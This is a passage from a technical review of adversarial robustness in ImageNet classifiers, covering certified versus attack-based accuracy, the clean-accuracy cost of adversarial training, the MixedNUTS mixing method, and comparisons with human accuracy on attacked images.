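The 29.5 percent is a lower bound on one classifier's robust accuracy, and AdvXL's 70.4 percent at the same budget is an upper bound on another's, so the gap between them does not measure the accuracy lost by requiring a proof. AdvXL's true robust accuracy at budget 2 is at most 70.4 percent on the test images, with no proven lower bound above zero. The smoothed classifier's is at least 29.5 percent, with a small statistical risk of error, and at most its clean accuracy, which is about 60 percent at that noise level. Because these ranges overlap, the figures do not prove that AdvXL is the more robust of the two.

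Adversarial training is very probably more robust than smoothing, since AutoAttack would otherwise have to be wrong by 40 points, which would be unprecedented for a network with plain adversarial training. In 2020 Croce and Hein likewise judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 when the permitted changes are large. Smoothing is also much slower, since classifying one image takes thousands of passes through the network, and its random votes break RobustBench's rule that defences must be deterministic.

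Certified radii, like attack scores, are hard to compare across image sizes. A radius of 2 allows a smaller average change per pixel on an image 336 pixels wide than on one 224 pixels wide, so the radius means little unless the input size is stated.

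## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unmodified images. The cost is a difference between two models:

$$
\text{cost}=\text{clean accuracy of a reference model}-\text{clean accuracy of the robust model}
$$

ResNet-50 is the simplest case, because the list that Croce and colleagues publish includes an ordinary version tested on the same 5,000 images as the robust ones. The ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 76.52 percent. Salman and colleagues' robust version has 64.02 percent, which is 12.5 points lower, and the Robustness library's has 62.56 percent, which is 14.0 points lower. Wong and colleagues' low-compute version has 55.62 percent, which is 20.9 points lower. The loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on how the robust network was trained, even when the architecture and the ordinary network used for comparison are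 the same.

The loss in clean accuracy depends just as much on the model used for comparison. The Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 78.92 percent, 2.4 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50, so this comparison shows no loss. It is plainly the wrong comparison, since an ordinary Swin-L would do better than a ResNet-50, but the right one isn't obvious.

### VanillaBench

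*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench entries with that of several standard, or "vanilla", references. The 30 ImageNet models among the entries have a mean clean accuracy of 73.12 percent. Most of the references come from Papers with Code, a website that collects benchmark results. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy relative to three of them and to the ordinary ResNet-50, with two individual models for comparison. A negative drop means that the robust model is more accurate.

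| Reference | Its clean accuracy (%) | Mean cost, 30 models (points) | Cost for Swin-L | Cost for AdvXL's ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 91.00 | 17.9 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Median of the ten best | 89.85 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 6.0 |
| Median of all listed models | 82.60 | 9.5 | 3.7 | −1.3 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 3.4 | −2.4 | −7.4 |

Bunzel also compared every ImageNet entry with a standard network of the same or nearly the same architecture. The entries' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average, with individual results ranging from 20.5 points lower to 0.4 points higher. This average is the most useful of the figures because the others mix the effect of adversarial training with the difference between old and new architectures.

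The 0.4-point gain probably comes from counting an ordinary model as a robust one. RobustBench lists 29 hardened ImageNet models plus the ordinary ResNet-50, and Bunzel's 73.12 percent is the average clean accuracy of all 30. The 29 alone average 73.01 percent. Both ends of the range also imply the same reference accuracy of 76.13 percent, since Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 is 20.51 points below it and the ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.39 points above. The only "robust" model that beats its standard counterpart therefore appears to be a second measurement of the same ordinary ResNet-50. Without it, the mean loss in clean accuracy rises to about 8.8 points, and every hardened model scores below its reference.

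Bunzel also credits the smallest gap to any Papers with Code reference, 1.02 points, to a ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues, but the number fits MixedNUTS, whose clean accuracy is 81.48 percent. The chart captions give the ImageNet reference as 93.58 percent, although no ImageNet reference in the tables exceeds 91.00. The robust accuracies are AutoAttack scores, so MeanSparse still leads with 62.12 percent instead of its corrected 58.92. Using the corrected score wouldn't change the clean accuracies or which ten ImageNet models are the most robust. Those ten have a mean clean accuracy of 77.94 percent.

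A more serious problem is the training data. Bunzel calculated each reference twice, once for all standard models and once for those without extra training data, and the best ImageNet score is 91.00 percent both times. That score belongs to CoCa, which its developers call an image-text foundation model, so it almost certainly learned from more than ImageNet. Bunzel used a label in Papers with Code to exclude models with extra training data and acknowledges that the label may be imperfect. Part of the 17.9-point gap therefore reflects CoCa's larger training set.

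The architecture comparison may instead understate the loss of clean accuracy. For networks in the torchvision library, Bunzel used the weights from the original training recipes rather than the improved ones that torchvision also offers. Many of the robust models had modern augmentation and long training. Ordinary networks with the same augmentation and training length would be more accurate, so the loss would be greater than 8.5 points.

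VanillaBench covers only RobustBench entries, so it leaves out AdvXL. Bunzel's finding that no robust ImageNet model exceeds any of the Papers with Code references holds only within that list, since AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9 percent is above the median of 82.60 percent. Within the list, the gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has also narrowed quickly. The 2020 entries average 60.25 percent, 30 points below the best standard model up to that year. The 2024 entries average 77.35 percent, less than 14 points below the best standard model up to 2024.

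### How many correct answers survive the attack

An image that counts as robust must also be correct before the attack, so robust accuracy splits into two factors:

$$
\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times\text{survival ratio}
$$

The survival ratio is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under attack. All figures below are percentages at 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Survival ratio |
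|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Robustness library | 62.56 | 29.22 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-50, Wong and colleagues | 55.62 | 26.24 | 47.2 |
| ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | 34.96 | 54.6 |
| Swin-B, Mo and colleagues | 74.66 | 38.30 | 51.3 |
| Swin-B, Liu, Dong and colleagues | 76.16 | 56.16 | 73.7 |
| Swin-L, Liu, Dong and colleagues | 78.92 | 59.56 | 75.5 |
| ViT-g/14, AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 | 84.6 |

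The first two networks have nearly the same survival ratio, so the three-point difference in their robust accuracy comes from one network recognising more unmodified photographs. The two Swin-B networks differ by only 1.5 points in clean accuracy, but an attacker can overturn about half of the first network's correct answers and only about a quarter of the second's.

About 4 points of AdvXL's lead over Swin-L come from higher clean accuracy and nearly 8 from better survival under attack. If AdvXL's ViT-g/14 had the same clean accuracy but Swin-L's survival ratio, its robust accuracy would be 63.3 percent. The ViT-g/14 misclassifies 16 of every 100 images without any attack and another 13 only under attack. More than half of its errors under attack are therefore images it would get wrong anyway, and a perfect defence would raise its robust accuracy only to its clean accuracy of 83.9 percent.

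The survival ratio alone is not a useful ranking. A classifier that labels every image "goldfish" has a ratio of 100 percent, because no attack can change its output. A less extreme network can also raise its ratio by misclassifying the images it used to classify correctly with the least confidence, which lowers the denominator without making the network more robust on any other image.

### Whether the cost is inherent

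Researchers suspected early on that accuracy and robustness conflict. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and fitted a curve on which the L-infinity change needed to fool a network with 76 percent accuracy is only about half as large as for one with 57 percent. One proposed explanation is that a network must be sensitive to small details to tell similar classes apart, such as dog breeds, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity. The results in VanillaBench fit this explanation. The robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models face the same limit on the attacker's changes, on images of the same size. Compared with standard networks of exactly the same architecture, their clean accuracy is lower by a mean of 7.9 points with ten classes and 14.0 points with a hundred. CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, so the number of classes may not fully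 explain the difference.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, went further and proved that on some tasks the cost is unavoidable. Their artificial task has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and each example has one strong feature and *d* weak ones:

$$
x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)
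$$

With *p* = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95 percent accuracy. A single weak feature is almost useless, because it is shifted only 0.03 towards the correct class and its random variation is more than thirty times as large. But averaging all 10,000 cancels most of that variation, and the sign of the average gives the correct class 99.9 percent of the time. Ordinary training will learn to rely on this average.

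An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 hardly affects a strong feature of +1 or −1, but can move the weak features' average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier that relied on that average is then right only 0.1 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent accuracy with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is nearly five points lower than the first classifier's.

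No cleverer classifier can avoid the conflict. After the attack, a typical example looks just like an unmodified example of the other class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. Those unlucky examples make up 5 percent of the data. A classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, and it is right about the attacked lookalikes only where it would make that mistake. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

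$$
\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta
$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy can have at most 19 percent robust accuracy, and one with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent. More training data can't raise these limits, because they come from the task itself.

Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on real images, using training sets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With the full training sets it lowered clean accuracy, which doesn't suggest that a shortage of data causes the loss.

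The question is whether photographs resemble this task. There would be no conflict if the features that survive an attack identified every class perfectly (*p* = 1). *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is the realistic case. The paper reports the L-infinity distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including a version of ImageNet restricted to some of its classes. In that version, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.180 apart, or 46 steps on the 0–255 scale. The closest test and training images from different classes were 57 steps apart. At a limit of 4 steps, the permitted regions around two images can meet only if the images are within 8 steps of each other.

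They use such a separation to derive a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy. It measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. If the classes are at least 2*r* apart, a change smaller than *r* leaves the input within *r* of its own class and more than *r* from every other class, so the answer stays the same.

This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, because the two results apply to different data. In the artificial task, any combination of weak features can occur in either class, so the classes overlap and the separation condition fails. The condition probably holds for photographs, but it is weak. Two images are far apart in L-infinity distance if a single colour value differs a lot, which is true of almost any two photographs, even of the same dog. The measurement shows that an attacker can't turn a test image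 into a known image of another class, but not that a network can learn from 1.28 million examples how to label the images in between. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of every class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than the underlying distribution, and they didn't measure the full ImageNet, which includes many similar breeds.

They attribute the loss of clean accuracy to training methods instead. The robust networks they tested were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap for two of the three robust training methods and improved both clean and robust accuracy on test images.

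AdvXL offers mixed evidence of a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. When Wang and colleagues went from one attack step to three in the short final stage of training a ViT-B/16, robustness rose by 1.9 points, apparently at the expense of 2.0 points of clean accuracy. But in the long first stage, the extra steps lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points without improving robustness.

More data raised both clean and robust accuracy in AdvXL's runs, so today's robust networks have not yet reached a fixed limit on clean accuracy. This doesn't show that the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks shrinks with more data, because ordinary networks improve too. Testing that would require comparing AdvXL with the same model trained on the same web images without attacks, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. Neither theorem predicts a figure for ImageNet, so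 it is not yet known how much of the gap, if any, is unavoidable.

### What MixedNUTS recovers

Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy without retraining. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues with an ordinary ConvNeXt V2-L, which has 86.18 percent clean accuracy and no robustness. The method works because robust networks tend to have much higher confidence in their correct answers than in their mistakes, even when the inputs they classify correctly are under attack and the ones they misclassify are not. Ordinary networks under attack, by contrast, often give wrong answers with extremely high confidence.

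The ordinary network therefore gets one small vote of fixed size, however confident it is. With *g* for its chosen class, written as a list with a one for that class and zeros elsewhere, and *h* for the Swin-L's scores, the combined output is

$$
(1-\alpha)\,g(x)+\alpha\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(M(h(x))\big)
$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. The function *M* exaggerates the Swin-L's differences in confidence:

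1. It rescales the 1,000 class scores to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
2. It adds a constant *c* (−0.286 for ImageNet) and pushes negative values to about zero.
3. It raises the result to the power *p* (2.71) and multiplies it by *s* (0.0235).

The weight α is 0.997, so the ordinary network's output has a weight of 0.003. It can change the Swin-L's prediction only if the Swin-L's leading class is ahead by less than about 0.003 in probability. If the leading class has a rescaled score of 8 and all other scores are near zero, its probability after the transformation is about 28 percent, and the ordinary network cannot change the prediction. With a leading score of 4 instead, the probability is only about 0.2 percent, barely above the 0.1 percent of a random guess, and the ordinary network determines the prediction.

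To find the constants, Bai and colleagues attacked the Swin-L on 1,000 images, which took just under three hours on one graphics processor. They then tried 512 combinations of *s*, *p* and *c*. For each, they set α to protect 99 percent of the Swin-L's correct answers under attack from being overruled, and they kept the combination that protected the fewest of its mistakes on clean images. The search took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

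The mixture has 81.48 percent clean accuracy and 58.50 percent robust accuracy. Compared with the Swin-L alone, it gets 128 more of the 5,000 unmodified images right and withstands attack on 53 fewer. The 5,000 include the 1,000 images used for tuning. On the other 4,000, the scores are slightly lower, at 81.20 and 57.93 percent. Sampling error could explain the difference, and tuning only four constants leaves little room for overfitting. Running both networks takes twice as much computation as running the Swin-L alone.

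The robust accuracy should be interpreted with some care, because the ordinary network's fixed vote has no gradient for an attack to follow. Bai and colleagues used a smooth substitute for the mixture to guide their attack, then tested the resulting images on the real mixture. A second version of the attack, which worked like BPDA, gave 58.62 percent. This is close to the first result, which makes a large hidden weakness less likely.

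Picking one of the two networks at random for each image, with the odds set to average 81.48 percent clean accuracy, would leave only about 39 percent robust accuracy if the attacker could adapt to each choice. MixedNUTS keeps nearly 20 points more. Robustness like the Swin-L's therefore doesn't require clean accuracy as low as the Swin-L's, at least for anyone willing to run a second network. On CIFAR-10, mixing also beat TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, even after Bai and colleagues enlarged the TRADES network to the size of the mixture.

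But the recovered answers are fragile, because they come mostly from images that the Swin-L gets wrong and the ordinary network gets right, and an attacker can easily fool the ordinary network. The survival ratio therefore falls from 75.5 to 71.8 percent. This is roughly what one would expect from Tsipras and colleagues' weak features, which improve accuracy as long as there is no attack, and which MixedNUTS uses only when the robust network is uncertain. The mixture is still 4.7 points less accurate on clean images than the ConvNeXt V2-L.

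AdvXL improved the trade-off much further, with 2.4 points more clean accuracy than MixedNUTS and 12.5 points more robust accuracy. The two approaches can be combined, since MixedNUTS can use any robust network as its base. Bai and colleagues didn't test it with an AdvXL network, which would have less clean accuracy left to recover.

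## How far the models are from human vision

A white-box attack needs gradients, and nobody can compute those for a human brain, so researchers make attack images with networks and show them to people. This is a much weaker test than the one networks face on the leaderboard. The difference can be large, as Kannan and colleagues found when they compared black-box and white-box scores. A person's score on these images is therefore an even looser upper estimate of their robust accuracy than an AutoAttack score is of a network's.

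None of the studies discussed here showed people ImageNet photographs altered by up to 4/255 and asked them to pick from the 1,000 classes, so there is no measured human accuracy to compare directly with the 71.0 percent record. The closest experiments used larger changes, shorter viewing times, other photographs or far fewer classes.

### Brief glimpses and small biases

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) took the label people give to the unaltered photograph as the correct answer for the altered one, assuming that a small change does not affect the true class. They needed this definition because if the correct answer were whatever people say about the altered image, no image could fool people.

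"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" grouped ImageNet classes into dogs, cats, spiders, snakes, broccoli and cabbages, because few people can identify specific breeds such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever. It added a layer to each of ten networks to blur images roughly as the eye does, then altered each photograph to fool all ten at once. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as dog and cat.

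People made more mistakes on these images than on photographs with the same change added upside down, which is equally strong but hardly affects networks. The difference was modest, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 9 percentage points reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) for what appears to be the same data. The attacks succeeded between 57 and 89 percent of the time against two networks that had not been used to make them.

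Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" in a test that offered only "dog" and "cat". People picked the attack's class more than half the time, so the change did more than make the picture harder to recognise. The attacks generally failed when people had unlimited time. In a later untimed test by Veerabadran and colleagues, 50 people misclassified 13.5 percent of attacked cats and dogs, and 8.9 percent when the change was flipped. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may simply have covered up useful parts of the animal.

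The main experiments used limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels, a range that includes the ImageNet limit. Participants looked at two altered copies of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. In some experiments the photograph showed something else, such as an omelette. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, and they made the choice predicted from the networks 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At the 2-level limit, people in one experiment made the predicted choice 52 percent of the time, while a network not used to make the images made it 85.3 percent of the time.

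That is a bias in choosing between two nearly identical pictures, which is different from misnaming an object. When people classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255. This is probably the best evidence that ordinary attacks at 4/255 would reduce people's accuracy only slightly, though the photographs came from COCO and OpenImages and the task had far fewer than 1,000 classes.

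Researchers disagree about how much human and machine mistakes have in common. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks on adversarial images, and that this agreement fell almost to chance under tighter controls. Some of the agreement seemed to come from guessing based on colour and other superficial features. Veerabadran and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their participants chose differently between the same two pictures when asked about a different class.

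### Changes made with robust networks

These small effects came from attacks on mostly ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) instead used adversarially trained ResNet-50s to make the images, and the effect on people was very large.

In one experiment, 119 people recruited online saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine classes, such as dog, frog and crab. When the images had been altered by an attack on robust networks with an L2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer named the original class. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same budget had almost no effect on people. When the attack on the robust networks aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds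 made little difference.

A budget of 30 is far larger than the ImageNet test allows, however. On a 224-pixel image, it allows every colour value to change by about 20 levels. The largest change allowed under the test's limit of 4/255 has an L2 length of 6.1. Even the most effective network needed a budget of about 9 to get people to choose the target class 10 percent of the time. Networks trained against L-infinity changes, as the record models are, were much less effective at influencing people's choices than those trained against L2 changes.

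This doesn't make people immune at 4/255. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that a change typically has to be about twice as large to disrupt a person as much as it would a second robust ResNet-50. Researchers commonly test such networks with a budget of length 3, so a change of length 6 would affect people roughly as much as a change at that budget affects the network.

Their result also suggests that human accuracy may depend on which network the images were made to fool. To fool a more robust network, an attacker must make larger changes to features that people also use, so people may do worse on those images.

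### Attack images that no longer show their class

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their best network, which kept 73.71 percent accuracy, and collected the 2,629 of 10,000 test images it misclassified. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the attacked images.

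On average, the three people were right on about 64 percent of these images. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46 percent. This estimate is generous, because they never saw those 7,371 images and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Some of their errors were unrelated to the attack, since they also misjudged some of the unaltered images.

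Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3 percent of the test set. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the attack had in effect drawn another animal or vehicle. The others showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent.

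The finding undermines the benchmark's assumption that no permitted change alters the true label. If an attack changed a picture of a horse so much that people saw something else, a network would still be scored as correct for answering "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues found that their scaling laws also level off near 90 percent, and they take this as support for the human figure. The match is suggestive, but the human figure depends on which network the attack targeted, so it could be different for another network.

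There are several reasons not to carry the 90 percent over to ImageNet:

- The ImageNet limit is half as large, which should leave more of the original object visible.
- A CIFAR-10 picture is so small that a few altered patches can remove most of what identifies a deer. An ImageNet photograph has far more detail to fall back on.
- Turning one CIFAR-10 class into another, such as a dog into a truck, takes a lot, but a slight change to the coat might be enough to make one terrier look like another, so ImageNet could have more invalid images in its finest classes.

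The first two suggest that people would lose less accuracy on ImageNet, and the third suggests that they would lose more. Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects appear in ImageNet pictures at 16/255, which shows that the problem exists at larger limits, but none of these studies counted invalid images at 4/255.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

Another way to compare networks with people is to drop the perturbation limit and ask whether they put the same things in the same class. Reznik and colleagues did this with four adversarially trained models from ARES-Bench: a ResNet-101, a ViT-B, a ConvNeXt-L and a Swin-L. They generated pictures on which two of the models confidently disagree. If the first model should answer *A* and the second *B*, the search minimises

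$$
-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)
$$

where *f* is the probability that a model gives to its assigned class. The loss approaches zero only if both models are nearly certain of different answers.

The pictures *x* came from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The search varied the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels, so the results still looked more or less like objects. It also needed no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere. Eight classes, including lion, race car and golden retriever, give 56 ordered pairs. With six pairs of models and three pictures for each combination of class pair and model pair, there were 1,008 images.

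Sixty people then chose between the two disputed classes, without a time limit, and said how sure they were. Each picture received ten judgements. The table shows how often different judges agreed, in percent.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A participant and a model that the picture was made to mislead | 48.6–51.3 |
| A participant and one of the four models, on pictures made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0 |
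| A participant and one of 17 other RobustBench models | 60.7–73.2 (mean 67.3) |
| Two of the 17 models | 67.2 |
| Two participants | 81.3 |

The first row is less damaging than it looks, because the result follows partly from the experiment's design. The two models always disagree and the participant can pick only one of their answers, so every response agrees with exactly one model. The four scores therefore have to average 50 percent. The experiment could still have found one model that was clearly closer to people than its rivals, but it didn't. A simulated network with human-like preferences scored between 85.5 and 87.9 percent on the pictures made to mislead it. On pictures where all ten people agreed, the real models' scores still ranged from 45.3 to 54.5 percent.

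The 17 other models are better evidence of a general difference, because none of them was used to make the pictures, and Reznik and colleagues left out models closely related to the four that were. On the same images, a model agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. That figure applies only to pictures chosen to make robust networks disagree. People and networks would nearly always agree on ordinary photographs of lions and race cars.

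These results don't contradict the models' robustness as the leaderboard defines it, because adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer only within 4 levels of a training photograph, and these pictures are far outside that range. But they are evidence against using robust accuracy as a measure of human likeness. Across the 17 models, agreement with people had no significant correlation with accuracy under PGD-100, clean accuracy or model size. With so few models, only a correlation of roughly 0.5 or more would have been significant, so a weak link is possible.

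### What people score on ImageNet

Even without an attack, people don't reach 100 percent on ImageNet. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), an annotator who practised on 500 images then got 5.1 percent of 1,500 wrong. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, got 12.0 percent of 258 wrong. These are top-5 errors, so an answer counted as correct if any of five guesses matched the label. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so someone who recognised a turtle could guess all five without having to tell them apart.

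*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared people with networks, allowing one guess per image but accepting any label that fits the picture. The five participants, all researchers on the study, trained on 3,000 images and had a 400-page labelling guide. They scored between 91.9 and 97.3 percent on 1,000 validation images. By the same rule, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 84.2 percent and the best network of the time scored 95.5 percent. The people made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best participant scored above 99 percent.

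The same people scored within a point of their ImageNet accuracy on ImageNet-V2, while the networks in the comparison lost about 5 to 8 points. The networks are therefore less robust than people even when no one is attacking them. Adversarial training doesn't seem to reduce this loss, since the robust networks that Liu, Dong and colleagues tested lost about as much accuracy on ImageNet-V2 as an ordinary ResNet-50.

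The standard score counts only the original label as correct, and that label is often arbitrary or wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to recheck the validation set. The paper reports that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3 percent of images have several valid labels and that 3.8 percent show nothing from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper actually shows a sidewinder, a species that looks almost the same to a non-expert.

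Other counts differ. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2 percent of images had several valid labels, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate that about 20 percent of labels are wrong. The counts depend heavily on who checks the labels and which images they check. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), the researchers sent only 24,889 of the 50,000 images to human raters and kept the original label wherever all their models agreed with it, so they would have missed any error that every model had learned. Volkov and colleagues' annotators weren't wildlife experts, and a second round of checks was still under way.

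If 12 percent of the labels are wrong, an observer who always named the true object could score at most 88 percent. The best standard model in VanillaBench scores 91.00 percent. Unless the estimate of 12 percent is too high, that model matches a wrong label on at least 3 images in 100, presumably because it has learned patterns in the labeling. An observer who picked at random among the valid labels would score roughly 73 percent, assuming two valid labels per ambiguous image and wrong labels spread evenly.

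Ambiguous images also make robust accuracy look worse than it is. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard and a mouse, and an untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the answer from "desk" to "keyboard", even though both are right. *When does dough become a bagel?* reports that nearly half of the remaining mistakes of top models on a multi-label version of ImageNet were valid answers, but 40 percent were obviously wrong to human reviewers.

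Label errors may matter less for the order of the leaderboard. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that correcting or removing them left the relative ranking of ImageNet models unchanged, though Volkov and colleagues say that their earlier partial relabelling shifted some rankings.

### The gap in points

These figures allow a rough estimate of how trained people would score under the leaderboard's rules. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, networks typically scored 8.9 points lower when only the original label counted than when any valid label did. The estimate assumes the same drop for people, and a loss under attack of between zero and 7.3 points. The upper figure is the share of invalid images on CIFAR-10, used because there is no figure for ImageNet.

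| | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained person, any valid label accepted (%) | 91.9 | 97.3 |
| Deduction for the single original label (points) | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Deduction for the attack (points) | 7.3 | 0 |
| Estimated human score (%) | 75.7 | 88.4 |
| Lead over the 71.0 percent record (points) | 4.7 | 17.4 |

So the record is 29 points below a perfect score but perhaps only 5 to 17 points below trained people. The 17-point gap fits the 88 percent limit that wrong labels impose. AdvXL's clean accuracy of 83.9 percent is within the range of 83 to 88 percent that the table implies for people without an attack. Most of the gap therefore comes from the attack, which lowers AdvXL's accuracy by 12.9 points and people's by an unknown but probably smaller amount.

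The deduction for the single label is the least certain part. Networks trained on ImageNet learn which of several objects the label tends to name, but people haven't had that training. With Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, such networks gained at most 1.2 points, while multimodal language models gained 5 to 6. If people resemble the language models in this respect, the human score on the original labels would be several points lower than in the table, and the smallest gap could disappear.

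The estimate also describes people who spent months with the dataset. Someone without that training would confuse many of the 118 dog breeds and might well score below 71 percent even without an attack. The estimate also covers only attacks made against networks. If an attacker could optimise an image against a particular person's visual system, that person's robust accuracy might be much lower, and no experiment so far rules this out.

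Comparing models and people on only the 590 object classes would avoid most of these difficulties, since trained people make almost no mistakes on those classes, which also have fewer labeling problems. RobustBench publishes only totals over all 1,000 classes, but anyone with the attacked images could calculate a model's score on the object classes and show the same images to people.
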